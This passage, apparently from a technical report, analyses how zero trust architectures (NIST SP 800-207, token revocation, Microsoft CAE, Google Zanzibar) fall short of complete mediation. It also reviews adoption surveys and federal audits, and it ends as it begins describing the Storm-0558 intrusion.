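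NIST SP 800-207 concludes that an enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its place in the flow of traffic, so the zone behind it should be as small as possible. Airlines follow the same reasoning when staff scan boarding passes at the aircraft door. The scan is a second enforcement point, much closer to the resource, and it stops a screened passenger from boarding the wrong flight.

In these terms, perimeter security is a single checkpoint with the whole company in the boarding area. Despite its name, zero trust divides that area into smaller ones rather than removing it, and SP 800-207 refers only to "shrinking" the zones. How much remains unchecked depends on where an organisation puts its enforcement points. SP 800-207 describes four arrangements, and one organisation may use several at once.

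| Arrangement | Where the check takes place | What may go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and gateway | On the company's laptop and directly in front of each resource | What the user does inside the resource once the channel is open |
| Enclave gateway | At the edge of a group of resources, such as a data centre | Traffic between resources in the group |
| Portal | At a single gateway that users reach without special software | The condition of the user's device between visits |
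| Application sandbox | At a gateway that accepts only approved programs running in sealed compartments on the device | The rest of the device, and flaws in the approved programs |

The enclave gateway is meant for old systems, such as databases that have no interface for working with a gateway of their own. The organisation instead puts one gateway in front of several of them. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that this gateway may be unable to protect each resource individually, and that users may see resources they have no permission to use.

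If payroll, pensions and personnel records share such an enclave, an intruder who takes over the payroll server is already behind the gateway. He can then try the pension database without going through the gateway again, which is lateral movement on a smaller scale. The pension database may have its own login that stops him, but that login is separate from the zero trust components.

The portal suits contractors and people who use their own phones, since they don't have to install anything. But the organisation can examine a device only when it connects, and may not be able to monitor it continuously for malicious software or missing updates. A portal can also stand in front of an enclave, and then it shares the enclave's weakness. Outsiders can also find the portal and try to break in or flood it with traffic.

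A sandbox helps when the organisation can't examine the device. If malicious software on a laptop requests the personnel database, the enforcement point rejects the request because it does not come from an approved program. But the organisation must maintain the approved programs on every device and make sure each is secure, which may be more work than monitoring the devices.

### How the engine decides

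The engine decides whether to grant access using what NIST SP 800-207 calls a trust algorithm. The algorithm takes five kinds of input: the request itself, records about users, records about devices, the resource's own requirements, and intelligence about current attacks. NIST SP 800-207 describes two ways to combine them. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition listed for the resource. A score-based algorithm adds up the weighted inputs to get a confidence level and compares it with a threshold. If the score is too low, the engine may refuse access or grant less, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

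Score-based and criteria-based algorithms can give different results for the same request. Suppose membership of the human resources department is worth 40 points, a second factor at login 30, a company-managed computer 20 and up-to-date software 10. The personnel database requires more than 75 points. The woman from human resources logs in one evening with a second factor from her own up-to-date computer. She has 80 points, so the score-based algorithm lets her in. A criteria-based algorithm that requires all four conditions refuses her because the company does not manage the computer.

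The score has saved her a trip to the office. But a thief who tricks her out of her password and one-time code, and who keeps his own computer up to date, also scores 80. In a score, strong evidence of one kind makes up for missing evidence of another, and an attacker can choose which evidence to supply. The company could raise the threshold to 85, which would shut out both her and the thief but still admit a managed laptop that scores 90 because it lacks only the latest updates.

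NIST SP 800-207 anticipates a tuning period in which administrators find that the system refuses people it should admit, and adjust the numbers. It also notes that the weights may belong to a proprietary algorithm. An organisation that buys such a product may struggle to explain why a particular request succeeded, which is rarely a problem with an access control list.

The algorithms also differ in whether they use the user's recent history. An algorithm that evaluates each request alone is faster, but it may miss an attack that stays within the user's permissions. Keeping a history lets the algorithm detect a change in the user's pattern of requests. In NIST's example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and the system sends an alert if the number suddenly exceeds 100, even though each request would be allowed on its own.

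Rose and colleagues prefer algorithms that use history, especially combined with a score, and this is probably their best answer to stolen credentials. They concede that an attacker who has both the credentials and the laptop of a human resources employee may still be able to read the employee database. Using history can limit how much the attacker reads before somebody notices, but it won't reliably catch a patient intruder. Someone who copies 25 records a day looks like a normal employee, yet would have 500 records after twenty working days.

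The engine can also count records only if it receives information about each one. In the laptop example, it approved a connection to the database, and the records then travelled through an encrypted channel. Either the gateway has to interpret the database's traffic, or the database has to report which records people open. NIST SP 800-207 says that the engine must receive information on users' behaviour from the administrator and the enforcement points, but it doesn't explain how a gateway in front of an old database would obtain it.

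### Per request or per session

NIST SP 800-207 defines zero trust in terms of "per-request access decisions". Rose and colleagues warn against assuming that every later request is valid because the user once passed a basic login. Yet under the third tenet, the organisation grants access per session. The explanation adds that the organisation may have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently", not necessarily just before the session or transaction.

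These passages can be reconciled if "request" means a request to open a session. This fits the laptop example and the abstract of SP 800-207, which places authentication and authorization before a session begins. But it makes the definition much weaker, because an ordinary VPN gateway also decides on each request to connect. On this reading, NIST's definition differs in that each approval covers one resource instead of the whole network. That limits lateral movement much better, but it doesn't check every access.

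The other reading treats each attempt to read or change something as a request. NIST SP 800-207 also supports this reading, since it calls for access rules to be as granular as possible and describes criteria that apply to an action such as reading or writing. However, this reading is hard to reconcile with the third tenet, because a decision on every action would make a session-wide approval largely unnecessary.

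The sixth tenet falls between the two readings. It calls for continual monitoring during a session, "with possible reauthentication and reauthorization" as the organisation's policy prescribes. The policy might require a new check after a set time, when the user requests a new resource or modifies one, or when the user's activity is unusual. That policy should balance security against availability, usability and cost. An organisation could cite this tenet whether it checks again at every record or only every morning.

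A rule that triggers a check at every new resource comes close to complete mediation if each personnel record counts as a resource. If the whole database counts as one resource, the same rule triggers a single check in the morning and none for the rest of the day. The first tenet refers to data sources and services, which suggests the larger unit, whereas the "object" in Saltzer and Schroeder's principle could be a single file or segment of memory.

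Saltzer and Schroeder would probably have tolerated reusing the results of earlier access checks if the designers had weighed the consequences. But SP 800-207 treats this reuse as a normal part of the design and sets no upper limit on how long a session can last or how long ago "recently" can mean.

NIST's later guide is somewhat firmer. It describes repeated authentication and access verification throughout a session, and a policy engine that evaluates "each resource request it receives". This wording still doesn't cover every request, because one sent inside an open channel may never reach the engine.

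### The four requirements in NIST's text

SP 800-207 comes closest to complete mediation in identifying the source of a request. It treats the subject as a combination of user, application and device, so a valid password on an unknown computer is not enough. The organisation must recognise its own devices by credentials that it issued, not by details that an attacker can fake, such as the hardware address of a network card. However, SP 800-207 calls for a second factor only for "some or all" resources. It also accepts a level of confidence in the source's identity, whereas the 1975 paper required foolproof identification.

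NIST SP 800-207 meets the requirement to check every access to every object less fully, mainly because of sessions. A resource should be reachable only through an enforcement point, apart from a few basic services such as name lookup, and all business traffic passes through at least one. But the enforcement point might confirm only that the traffic belongs to an approved session.

SP 800-207 provides a mechanism for updating remembered results but leaves the timing to the adopter. The engine can withdraw an approval in the middle of a session, and the administrator then tells the enforcement point to close the connection. Redell's indirection gave the owner of a file a similar point of control. However, the engine can act only on the information in its records, and SP 800-207 does not specify how soon a dismissal or a stolen laptop must appear there.

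The adopter also has to decide most of what happens outside normal operation. Rose and colleagues suggest running a new system in reporting-only mode at first. In this mode, the system grants most requests, and administrators compare the logs with the policy they intend to enforce. It still refuses requests that fail second-factor authentication or come from a known attacker's address. This is sensible because few organisations write a complete policy at the first attempt, but it means that many of the checks don't block anyone during this period.

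If the policy engine or policy administrator becomes unreachable, new connections cannot start, and a single operational error could halt an entire organisation. NIST SP 800-207 treats this mainly as an availability problem, which can be reduced by keeping copies of these components in several locations. It also recommends revising emergency plans, since employees may not have their tokens or company devices with them in a crisis, but it doesn't specify what access they should then have.

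An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can grant anyone access to almost anything. NIST SP 800-207 asks the organisation to log these changes and make them subject to audit, which helps find a bad change after it has taken effect.

NIST SP 800-207 expects most organisations to run zero trust alongside the old perimeter "for an indefinite period", moving one business process at a time. The zero trust checks don't apply to processes still behind the perimeter. The document says attackers may concentrate on those processes and look for a way from there into the rest.

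### Applications made of many services

The laptop and the database are a simple case, with one user and one resource. Many newer applications consist of dozens of small programs, called microservices, which may run on different machines and in different companies' data centres. For instance, when an airline's boarding agent opens tonight's passenger list, the web page might call a flight service, which calls a booking service, which calls a database. Only the first of these calls passes through a gateway at the front.

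*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (SP 800-207A; Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) extends the standard to cloud-native applications. In its model, a small proxy called a sidecar sits beside each service and intercepts everything that goes in or out. Other proxies control traffic entering and leaving each group of services. This shrinks the implicit trust zone to roughly a single service.

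They want these enforcement points to have the properties of a security kernel, the small core of an operating system that guards access to everything else. The enforcement points must be "always invoked", verifiable and independent of the application's code. The "always invoked" requirement is the closest either NIST text comes to stating complete mediation outright, and it comes from the idea of the reference monitor.

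What the proxies check at each call is more of a compromise. A service proves its identity to another service with a certificate when it opens a connection, and does not prove it again for later calls on that connection. Chandramouli and Butcher say that services would ideally authenticate for every request, but that this would slow the application too much. They limit the damage by keeping connections short. A connection may last as long as the service's certificate is valid, or as little as 15 to 30 minutes, depending on the configuration. (Elsewhere they write that services authenticate each other during every request and response, which does not quite agree with this.)

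The requirements are stricter for the user. For each service request, the system must check that the user is authorized to act on the requested resource. Logging the user in again at every step would be impractical, so services pass the user's identity along in a signed token, which each service verifies. A service can then query an external decision point to find out whether the user has permission, or compare the request with the user information in the token.

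With the second option, a system can check every access and still act on old information. If the boarding agent has just moved to baggage handling, his token may still contain his old role. The booking service then finds the signature valid and the role sufficient, and returns the passenger list. Asking the external decision point would avoid this if its records are current, but would add a call to each request.

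The rules can be much finer than a firewall's. A firewall rule might let one range of addresses connect to another on port 443. Chandramouli and Butcher's sample rule also names the service that may call, permits it only to read, and confines it to the part of the other service under "/public". The rule does not distinguish between two passenger lists under that path. Chandramouli and Butcher say that more sophisticated rules are possible, and that the application may also do this part of the authorization itself.

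As of early December 2026, NIST had not replaced the original standard, and its publication record still listed the 2020 text by Rose and colleagues. Its practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, includes example systems built in a laboratory. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how to apply zero trust to AI agents. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

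NIST's *m-NGAC* (August 2026) deals more directly with the records inside a database. It explores a way to enforce access rules in the database itself, down to a single row, column or field. Such rules could let the woman from human resources see an employee's address but not his salary. They would also apply to someone who bypasses the application that normally controls access by connecting to the database directly or through a reporting tool.

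## How long does an approval outlast the facts behind it?

A service that checks a token at every request can still admit someone who lost permission half an hour ago, which violates the 1975 requirement to update remembered results when permissions change. Letting approvals last longer improves speed and reliability but weakens security, and an organisation can roughly estimate each effect with simple arithmetic.

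### How a service accepts a token on its own

When the airline's boarding agent logs in, a central login service issues him a token. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft of the token guidelines that NIST completed in September 2026, lists the minimum contents, which include the issuer, the user, the service the token is meant for, the time of issue, the period of validity and a digital signature. The login service signs the token with a private key. The passenger-list service has the matching public key, so it can verify that the token is genuine and unaltered.

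At each request, the passenger-list service checks the token's signature and expiry time and reads the agent's permissions from it, which it can do without contacting the login service. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the security firm ERNW, reports that Entra ID, the login service many companies rent from Microsoft, in most cases applies its access policies only when it issues a token, so what happens to the account afterwards makes no difference until the token expires.

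Designers let an approval outlast the facts behind it because querying the login service on every request would be slow and risky. If each query takes 100 milliseconds and a page needs 20 answers one after another, the page takes two seconds longer to load. The login service would also have to handle queries from every application in the company, and if it failed, all of those applications would stop working.

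NIST calls the two designs stateful and stateless. In a stateful design, a central server keeps a record of each session for applications to query. The draft describes this as typically more secure, because an administrator can end a session centrally, but historically less practical for large decentralised systems and rarely workable between organisations. Stateless designs rely on signed tokens and are somewhat less secure because tokens are hard to revoke.

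### How many requests get through

Suppose the airline's tokens are valid for 60 minutes and each user's software fetches a new one when the old one expires. The airline revokes the boarding agent's access at a random moment and stops issuing him tokens, but the passenger-list service checks only signatures and expiry times. His last token has between 0 and 60 minutes left, so he keeps his access for 30 minutes on average and 60 at most.

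If he clicks through passenger lists at two requests a minute, an average of 60 unauthorized requests succeed. A program using the same token at 50 requests a second makes an average of 90,000 (50 × 1,800 seconds), and 180,000 in the worst case. If a revocation signal reaches the passenger-list service within one second and the service acts on it immediately, the program makes at most 50 unauthorized requests.

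Once the facts behind an approval change, the number of unauthorized requests is the request rate multiplied by the time left before the approval expires. Programs can send requests much faster than people, so an approval lifetime that is tolerable for a person may be far too long for a program.

The average also assumes that the timing is random. If the login service allows early renewal, somebody who expects to be dismissed can fetch a new token just beforehand, and an intruder can renew every few minutes. Both would keep access for nearly the full hour. As with BeyondCorp, the count starts only when somebody records the change.

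### The price of asking every time

The passenger-list service could instead query a decision service on every request. A revocation would then take effect on the next request if the decision service's records were current. But the application would stop working if either service failed.

Suppose the application alone is available 99.95% of the time and the decision service 99.9%. If their failures are independent, both are available 0.9995 × 0.999 of the time, or about 99.85%. The application's yearly downtime therefore rises from about 4.4 hours to about 13.1 when it depends on the decision service. The assumption of independence matters little, because combined availability is 99.85% if the two never fail at the same time and 99.9% if every application failure falls within a decision service failure.

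These figures assume that the application fails closed, meaning that it refuses any request it cannot check. If it failed open, admitting those requests instead, it would keep its 99.95% availability, but for almost nine hours a year it would let people in without a current decision. An attacker would also have a reason to flood the decision service with traffic, since an outage would remove the check.

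Another of the eight principles from 1975, fail-safe defaults, favours failing closed. People soon complain when a system wrongly refuses them, whereas wrongly granted access can go unnoticed for a long time. But a hospital, for example, might reasonably let a doctor open a patient's allergy record during an outage and review the log the next day.

Signed tokens fall between these two policies. Suppose tokens last an hour and expire at evenly spread times. If the login service fails for ten minutes, only about one user in six needs a new token during the outage, and the others keep working with the approvals they already have.

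### Tokens that expire sooner

The simplest way to limit the damage is to make the token expire sooner. A login often produces two credentials: an access token, which services accept, and a refresh token, which goes only to the login service and is exchanged for the next access token. At each exchange, the login service can recheck the account and refuse to issue a new token.

NIST recommends in the draft that access tokens generally last no more than an hour, and less for riskier resources. Refresh tokens may last longer. With this arrangement, an organisation can stop issuing new access tokens to a client without having to make every access token revocable. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, a guideline for research organisations, also sets a default of one hour for tokens that services can verify offline, because in practice nobody can revoke them.

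The airline could choose five minutes instead of the conventional hour. The program in the example would then make 7,500 unauthorized requests on average rather than 90,000. But the login service would have to issue tokens 12 times as often. If 10,000 employees each had five applications open, it would handle about 167 renewals a second instead of 14.

Most login services could probably handle that load. The loss of resilience is more serious, because a ten-minute outage that used to interrupt one user in six now interrupts everyone. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, which documents the company's own remedy, reports that Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

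### Asking about the token

OAuth, a widely used set of standards for issuing tokens, includes a procedure called introspection. A service sends the token it has received to the login service, which replies with the token's current status. Some tokens are only reference numbers, so a service must use introspection to find out what they permit. Introspection is optional for a signed token that contains this information itself, and services usually skip it.

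Entra ID does not offer introspection. ERNW reports that Microsoft leaves it out because an extra round trip for every request would add too much overhead at its scale.

OAuth also has a standard for revoking a token, but the notice goes only to the login service, so a service that verifies signatures on its own never receives it. A third proposal, a list of revoked tokens that services could download at intervals, expired without becoming a standard. NIST nevertheless advises organisations to consider a newer proposal, the Token Status List, which was also a draft when NIST gave that advice.

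Introspection gives an up-to-date answer, but it reduces availability by the full amount calculated above. A service that stores each reply for a minute to reduce the load is again relying on a remembered result. The answer may also be too narrow, because an active token shows that the boarding agent's login is still good but does not by itself show that he may still open tonight's passenger list.

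### Sending out the change

The login service can also notify other services when something changes, as Multics did inside one machine.

Two specifications now standardise such notices. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how to deliver them, and *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines what they can contain. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes open identity standards, approved the final versions of both in September 2025. It said that sessions often last days or weeks, and that services relying on another organisation's login had no way to receive security updates during that time. It named Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters.

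Suppose that the airline's device management system finds that the boarding agent's laptop no longer meets the security policy.

1. The passenger-list service has already set up a stream, a standing arrangement to receive notices from the device management system.
2. The device management system writes a notice that identifies the laptop and gives its new status, "not-compliant". It signs the notice so that nobody can forge one.
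3. It pushes the notice to the passenger-list service, or holds it until the service next polls for news.
4. The passenger-list service verifies the signature, finds the sessions that involve this laptop and decides what to do about them.

The delivery method in the third step affects the delay. If the service polls once a minute, a program making 50 requests a second can make up to 3,000 before the notice arrives. A notice can also include the time of the change, which the service could use to search its log for requests it should have refused.

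In the fourth step, each deployment decides how to respond to the notice. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow responses ranging from treating it as informational to making enforcement mandatory, so a service could log the notice, leave the session open and still follow the specification.

CAEP has notices for a revoked session, a changed password or other credential, a change in risk level, and a change to the contents of a token. The last type would suit a boarding agent who moves to baggage handling, since it can report his new role while he stays logged in.

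However, *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) describes uses for session revocation, credential change and device compliance, but not for changes to token contents. A product has to support only one of these three uses to conform, so two conforming products may have no type of notice in common. The profile was also still a draft in September 2026, when its working group agreed to make changes and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

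A service that receives no notices cannot tell whether nothing has changed or the connection has broken. The profile therefore requires a way for the service to request a test notice. If none arrives, the service again has to choose whether to fail open or fail closed. Expiry times remain a useful backstop because a token eventually stops working even if every notice is lost.

### Microsoft's delays in practice

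Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation is based on CAEP and, according to ERNW, became generally available in January 2022. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra ID notifies services such as Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The next time the user's email program presents its token, Exchange rejects it, even though it has not expired. The rejection includes a message that makes the program discard its stored token and return to Entra ID, which re-evaluates the user and asks for a new login.

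A notice is sent when a user's account is deleted or disabled, the password changes, an administrator revokes all refresh tokens, multifactor authentication is enabled, or the user is found to be at high risk. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

ERNW measured the delay by sending a request every 10 seconds until the service refused one. Most revocations took 10 to 40 seconds on Teams and the file service SharePoint Online. On Exchange, they often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so these figures are rough, but all are within Microsoft's stated limit.

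Changes to group membership are much slower. Microsoft says they can take up to a day to work, because Entra ID has to copy them to each service. It advises administrators who need an immediate change to revoke the user's sessions manually. The delay is a weakness for complete mediation because moving somebody to another job is one of the most common changes of authority. An airline that dismisses a boarding agent and disables his account can expect to cut him off within minutes, but if it moves him to another job and only removes him from the boarding group, he may keep his access until the next day.

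The table shows the most unauthorized requests that could succeed during each delay.

| Delay | Where it applies | At 2 requests a minute | At 50 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | The prompt signal in the airline example | 1 | 50 |
| 40 seconds | Upper end of most SharePoint and Teams revocations measured by ERNW | 2 | 2,000 |
| 5 minutes | Slow Exchange revocations measured by ERNW | 10 | 15,000 |
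| 15 minutes | Upper figure that Microsoft gives for listed events | 30 | 45,000 |
| 60 minutes | A one-hour token with no signal | 120 | 180,000 |
| 24 hours | Upper figure that Microsoft gives for group changes | 2,880 | 4,320,000 |

Only rules about network location took effect with no measurable delay. Exchange already holds a copy of the location rule and can read the address a request comes from, so it doesn't have to wait for a notice. The result is therefore weak evidence for ERNW's view that the signalling mechanism is sound, but it does show how fast enforcement can be when a service has both the rule and the relevant fact.

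Microsoft lets Entra ID tokens last up to 28 hours, instead of the default one hour, because Entra ID can now withdraw them early. Microsoft says this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) confirms that the 28-hour figure was still current in September 2026, and warns that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good.

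The longer lifetime is safe only if every change that matters triggers a notice. If somebody steals a 28-hour token and none of the listed events happens, the thief can use it for up to 28 hours instead of 60 to 90 minutes. ERNW found that only seven services issued tokens that last this long, and that administrators can restore the shorter lifetime by setting how often users must log in.

Coverage is a bigger limitation. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, 33 (about 4.5%) supported Continuous Access Evaluation. These include some of the most heavily used, such as email and file storage, so the percentage understates how much everyday work is covered. But Azure Key Vault, which stores companies' encryption keys and passwords, showed no sign of support. The user's software also has to request a revocable token, and Microsoft's own programs regularly failed to. Guest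 accounts, which companies often give to contractors, are not covered.

### Zanzibar and the new enemy

These signals mostly concern whether a person may use a service at all. Permission to open a particular document adds a difficulty, because both the permission and the document can change.

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Google Drive, Calendar, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other services. Zanzibar records facts of the form "user U has relation R to object O", where the relation might be "viewer" and the user might be a group. When somebody opens a document, the application queries Zanzibar to check whether that person is a viewer of it. BeyondCorp leaves this check on individual objects to applications.

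Google keeps copies of the permissions in more than 30 places around the world so that a nearby server can answer quickly. A copy may be several seconds out of date, which can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem, in which a system applies an old permission to new content.

For instance, Alice removes Bob from a document's list of viewers at 12:00:00. She then asks Charlie to add a confidential paragraph, which he saves at 12:00:05. Bob opens the document at 12:00:08, but the nearest copy of the permissions includes changes only up to 11:59:58. That copy still lists Bob as a viewer, so a check against it would let him read a paragraph written after he lost access.

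Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which Pang and colleagues call a zookie. It contains only an encoded timestamp, not a permission as a login token does.

1. When Charlie saves the paragraph, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar answers this query from its latest data.
2. If the answer is yes, the reply includes a zookie with a timestamp later than every permission change that came before the edit.
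3. The application stores the zookie together with the new version of the document.
4. When Bob opens the document, the application sends the zookie with its query. Zanzibar must answer from data at least as recent as the timestamp.

The nearest copy is too old, so the server fetches fresher data from another region, finds that Alice has removed Bob and refuses him.

The method depends on ordering events correctly worldwide, even when Zanzibar has no record of what connects them, such as a phone call from Alice to Charlie. Google's Spanner database gives each change a timestamp consistent with cause and effect, so Bob's removal still comes before the edit it led to.

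The order of two permission changes can matter too. If Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves documents into it, a server that applied only the second change would show Bob the documents. Zanzibar evaluates each query as of a single moment, applying every change made by then and no later ones.

Even with a zookie, Bob may still be able to read the old text for a few seconds after his removal. If nobody edits the document after he is removed, its stored zookie is older than the removal, and Zanzibar may check his access against a slightly outdated copy of the permissions. Google accepts this short delay for old content but not for new content. An application that needs a stricter answer can require data that includes the removal, but the reply will be slower.

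This compromise makes Zanzibar fast because a nearby copy of the data can usually answer requests whose zookie is more than ten seconds old, and these outnumber requests with newer zookies by about a hundred to one. Zanzibar also rounds each evaluation timestamp up to the next whole second or ten-second mark, so that many queries can share stored results. It labels each stored result with the rounded timestamp and reuses it only for queries evaluated at that timestamp.

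As of the 2019 paper, Zanzibar held more than two trillion permission records on over 10,000 servers. During a week in December 2018, permission checks peaked at about 4.2 million a second. Even at peak, half of the ordinary checks took about 3 milliseconds or less, and 99.9% took about 93 milliseconds or less. Availability had stayed above 99.999% for three years, where an ordinary check counted as successful if Zanzibar answered within five seconds.

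Pang and colleagues say that applications have to fail closed, denying access when they get no answer. A decision service available 99.999% of the time would add only about five minutes a year to the application's downtime, compared with almost nine hours at 99.9%. Zanzibar therefore weakens the claim that querying a central service for every request cannot scale. But few organisations can run a decision service this reliable. Zanzibar itself also depends on copies and stored results, although Google has the advantage of controlling how old these can be when their age matters.

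### When remembering is compatible with complete mediation

The 1975 requirement is that a system update a remembered result when the user's authority changes. How long the system keeps the result is secondary. Multics could keep a descriptor indefinitely because any change to the access list reached it immediately. A one-hour token that a service checks only by signature does not meet the requirement, because the service has no way to learn of a change in the user's authority before the token expires.

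Pushed revocation meets the requirement only for the changes it covers. A system that reacts to a disabled account in 20 seconds but takes a day to react to a change in group membership complies closely for the first and hardly at all for the second. An organisation therefore has to check which of the facts behind each approval, such as the user's role, the laptop's condition and the document's access list, produce a signal when they change. It also has to make remembered approvals expire when signals stop arriving. Otherwise, nobody can withdraw those approvals if the connection fails or an attacker breaks it.

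Even then, some delay remains on any network, and a strict reading of the principle would not allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, which leaves room for a delay that the designer has measured and can justify. Whether a delay is justified depends on what the request can do. The airline might rely on an hour-old token to show a seat map, but query the decision service before it exports a passenger list or changes a bank account number, because it cannot undo the export and may not recover the money. NIST similarly advises organisations to consider single-use access tokens for high-risk applications.

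## How much do deployed systems check, and what have breaches shown?

Most organisations apply zero trust to only part of their systems. The size of that part is hard to establish because most of the figures come from surveys, often funded by companies that sell zero trust products.

The surveys also differ in what they count. Microsoft's *Zero Trust Adoption Report* (2021) and Okta's *The State of Zero Trust Security 2023* (2023) counted opinions and plans. Gartner (2024), a research firm, asked how much of the organisation zero trust would cover. Two other surveys, reported in Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice* and Security Point Break (2026), were about what organisations could enforce or see.

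| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | More than 1,200 security decision-makers, over 12 months to 2021 | Those who call zero trust critical | 96% |
| Okta | More than 800 IT and security decision-makers, 2023 | Organisations with a defined zero trust initiative | 61% |
| Gartner | 303 security leaders whose organisations had adopted zero trust or planned to, late 2023 | Those who expect it to cover at least 75% of their environment | 16% |
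| Route Fifty | 275 US federal civilian and defence IT and security leaders | Those who enforce policy consistently across AI agents, applications, devices and cloud services | 13% |
| Security Point Break | Organisations in a survey that the software company Zoho commissioned, 2026 | Those that can say with confidence who accesses what, when and why | 11.6% |

The shares fall as the survey questions get closer to complete mediation. Different people answered each survey, so the fall is not a measurement, but it suggests that the higher figures mean little. A company can have a "defined initiative" before it has changed a single application. The 13% figure probably understates progress a little, since AI agents are new and a department could fail that question because of them alone.

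Gartner reported that 63% of organisations worldwide had adopted zero trust fully or partially, but its survey is now three years old and left out organisations with no interest in zero trust. Even so, Gartner analyst John Watts said that a zero trust strategy typically covers half or less of an organisation's environment. A year before Gartner reported that figure, Watts had written that fewer than 1% of large enterprises were using zero trust, according to SiliconANGLE's *'Zero trust' was supposed to revolutionize cybersecurity* (2023). A change of definition explains the difference better than a year of growth does, because "partially" can describe a company that has moved one application.

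More recent vendor figures show the same gap between intention and practice. Ordr, a security vendor that compiles other firms' data, reports that 82% of organisations consider zero trust network access essential everywhere, but 17% have fully implemented it. Zero trust network access products replace the VPN with a check at the entrance to each application. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Zero Trust Report*, 30% of organisations began with this kind of access modernisation. A company that starts there gets the entry check early but may not check access to individual records for years.

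High coverage can also leave an intruder many targets. If a company with 200 internal applications puts 75% of them behind zero trust checks, 50 remain outside, and an intruder may need only one. Those 50 are likely to be the old and awkward applications, as Google found with its own exceptions.

### US federal agencies

After the SolarWinds intrusions, US President Biden issued an executive order in May 2021, and the Office of Management and Budget then told agencies to adopt zero trust architectures by the end of fiscal year 2024, according to Nextgov's *GAO Highlights Interoperability Challenges With Zero Trust*. Guidehouse, a consultancy, says federal reviews between 2024 and 2026 consistently found progress, but also found large portions of the work still at an early stage.

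The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, gives firmer numbers on narrower questions. It reviewed a federal programme that supplies agencies with security monitoring tools and that the government expects to support zero trust. Officials at 21 of 23 agencies said they had not fully implemented the programme's network security and data protection capabilities, and several blamed a lack of guidance. Officials at seven agencies complained of poor data, which their staff had to correct by hand. A policy engine that relied on such data would repeat the errors at every request.

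The Defense Department has until 2027 to adopt zero trust. GAO reviewed 24 of its major business IT programmes and found that four had no plan to do so by then. The other 20 may still have most of the work left to do, since planning is only an early step.

GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (June 2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies. Three systems fully implemented the three security practices GAO looked for, and five partially implemented them. The practices concern cloud security in general, and the result is weak evidence about the government as a whole because GAO selected the agencies. Still, the report provides an auditor's findings about particular systems, which surveys of managers don't.

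All these figures count agencies, programmes or systems. Measuring complete mediation would require counting requests, including those that reach data without a current check. To count those, an agency would first have to find the routes that bypass its checks.

### Nineteen builds in a laboratory

GAO also told Congress that the products an agency needs for zero trust don't always work together. NIST spent years on that problem while preparing its practical guide, which it completed in June 2025. It worked with 24 technology companies to build 19 example systems from commercial products.

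NIST's engineers set up four imitation enterprises with typical applications in an empty laboratory, then added zero trust components in stages. The first three builds used ordinary login and device management products to protect on-premises resources. Three more added cloud services, and the last 13 used more specialised designs, such as gateways around small groups of resources. The engineers then tested the builds with scenarios. In one, somebody uses a stolen password from a personal device. In another, a laptop stops complying with policy mid-session and should lose its connection.

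Two of the first three builds checked the user's identity and the laptop's identity and health before granting access, and repeated these checks during the session. Neither checked the server that held the resource. If an intruder had taken over that server, an employee could pass every check and then type confidential data into it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle concerns the authority of whoever makes the request, so it does not strictly require checking the server, but NIST considers authenticating both machines fundamental.

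The later builds exposed a problem that bears on the fourth requirement. A zero trust system often has several policy decision points from different vendors, and these do not usually share information. One may have data showing that a laptop is out of compliance while another has detected suspicious behaviour by its user, and each makes decisions without the other's information. In one build, a discovery tool could read compliance data from Microsoft's device manager but could not send anything back, so when the tool found a fault on certain devices, the login service did not receive the finding and could not block them.

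Each decision point also had its own policies, and NIST found it hard to understand them as a whole. A company that adopts zero trust to replace two hundred sets of rules may end up with five or six that are still inconsistent with each other.

The builds show that an organisation can assemble a working zero trust architecture from commercial products, provided the products integrate with each other. They can't show how much of a real company such a system would cover. NIST's engineers knew what was on their network because they had put it there, but NIST lists inadequate inventories among the main obstacles for other organisations. The laboratory also had no old, unsupported software and no executives demanding exceptions. NIST left out industrial control systems and Internet of Things devices, which are often the hardest to fit with modern identity checks.

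Laboratory tests also cannot show whether attackers succeed less often. NIST used software that imitates attacks to confirm that the defences responded. This is a reasonable test of whether a control is switched on, but a real attacker chooses a method after looking at the defences.

### Forged tokens at Microsoft

Real breaches test parts of a system that laboratory tests omit. In some of the best-documented recent breaches, the system checked access at the right time but still let the intruder in.

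The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account of such a case. The board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, investigated how Storm-0558, a group it links to the Chinese government, read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Google has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, the attack that led to BeyondCorp.

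The intrusion worked as follows.

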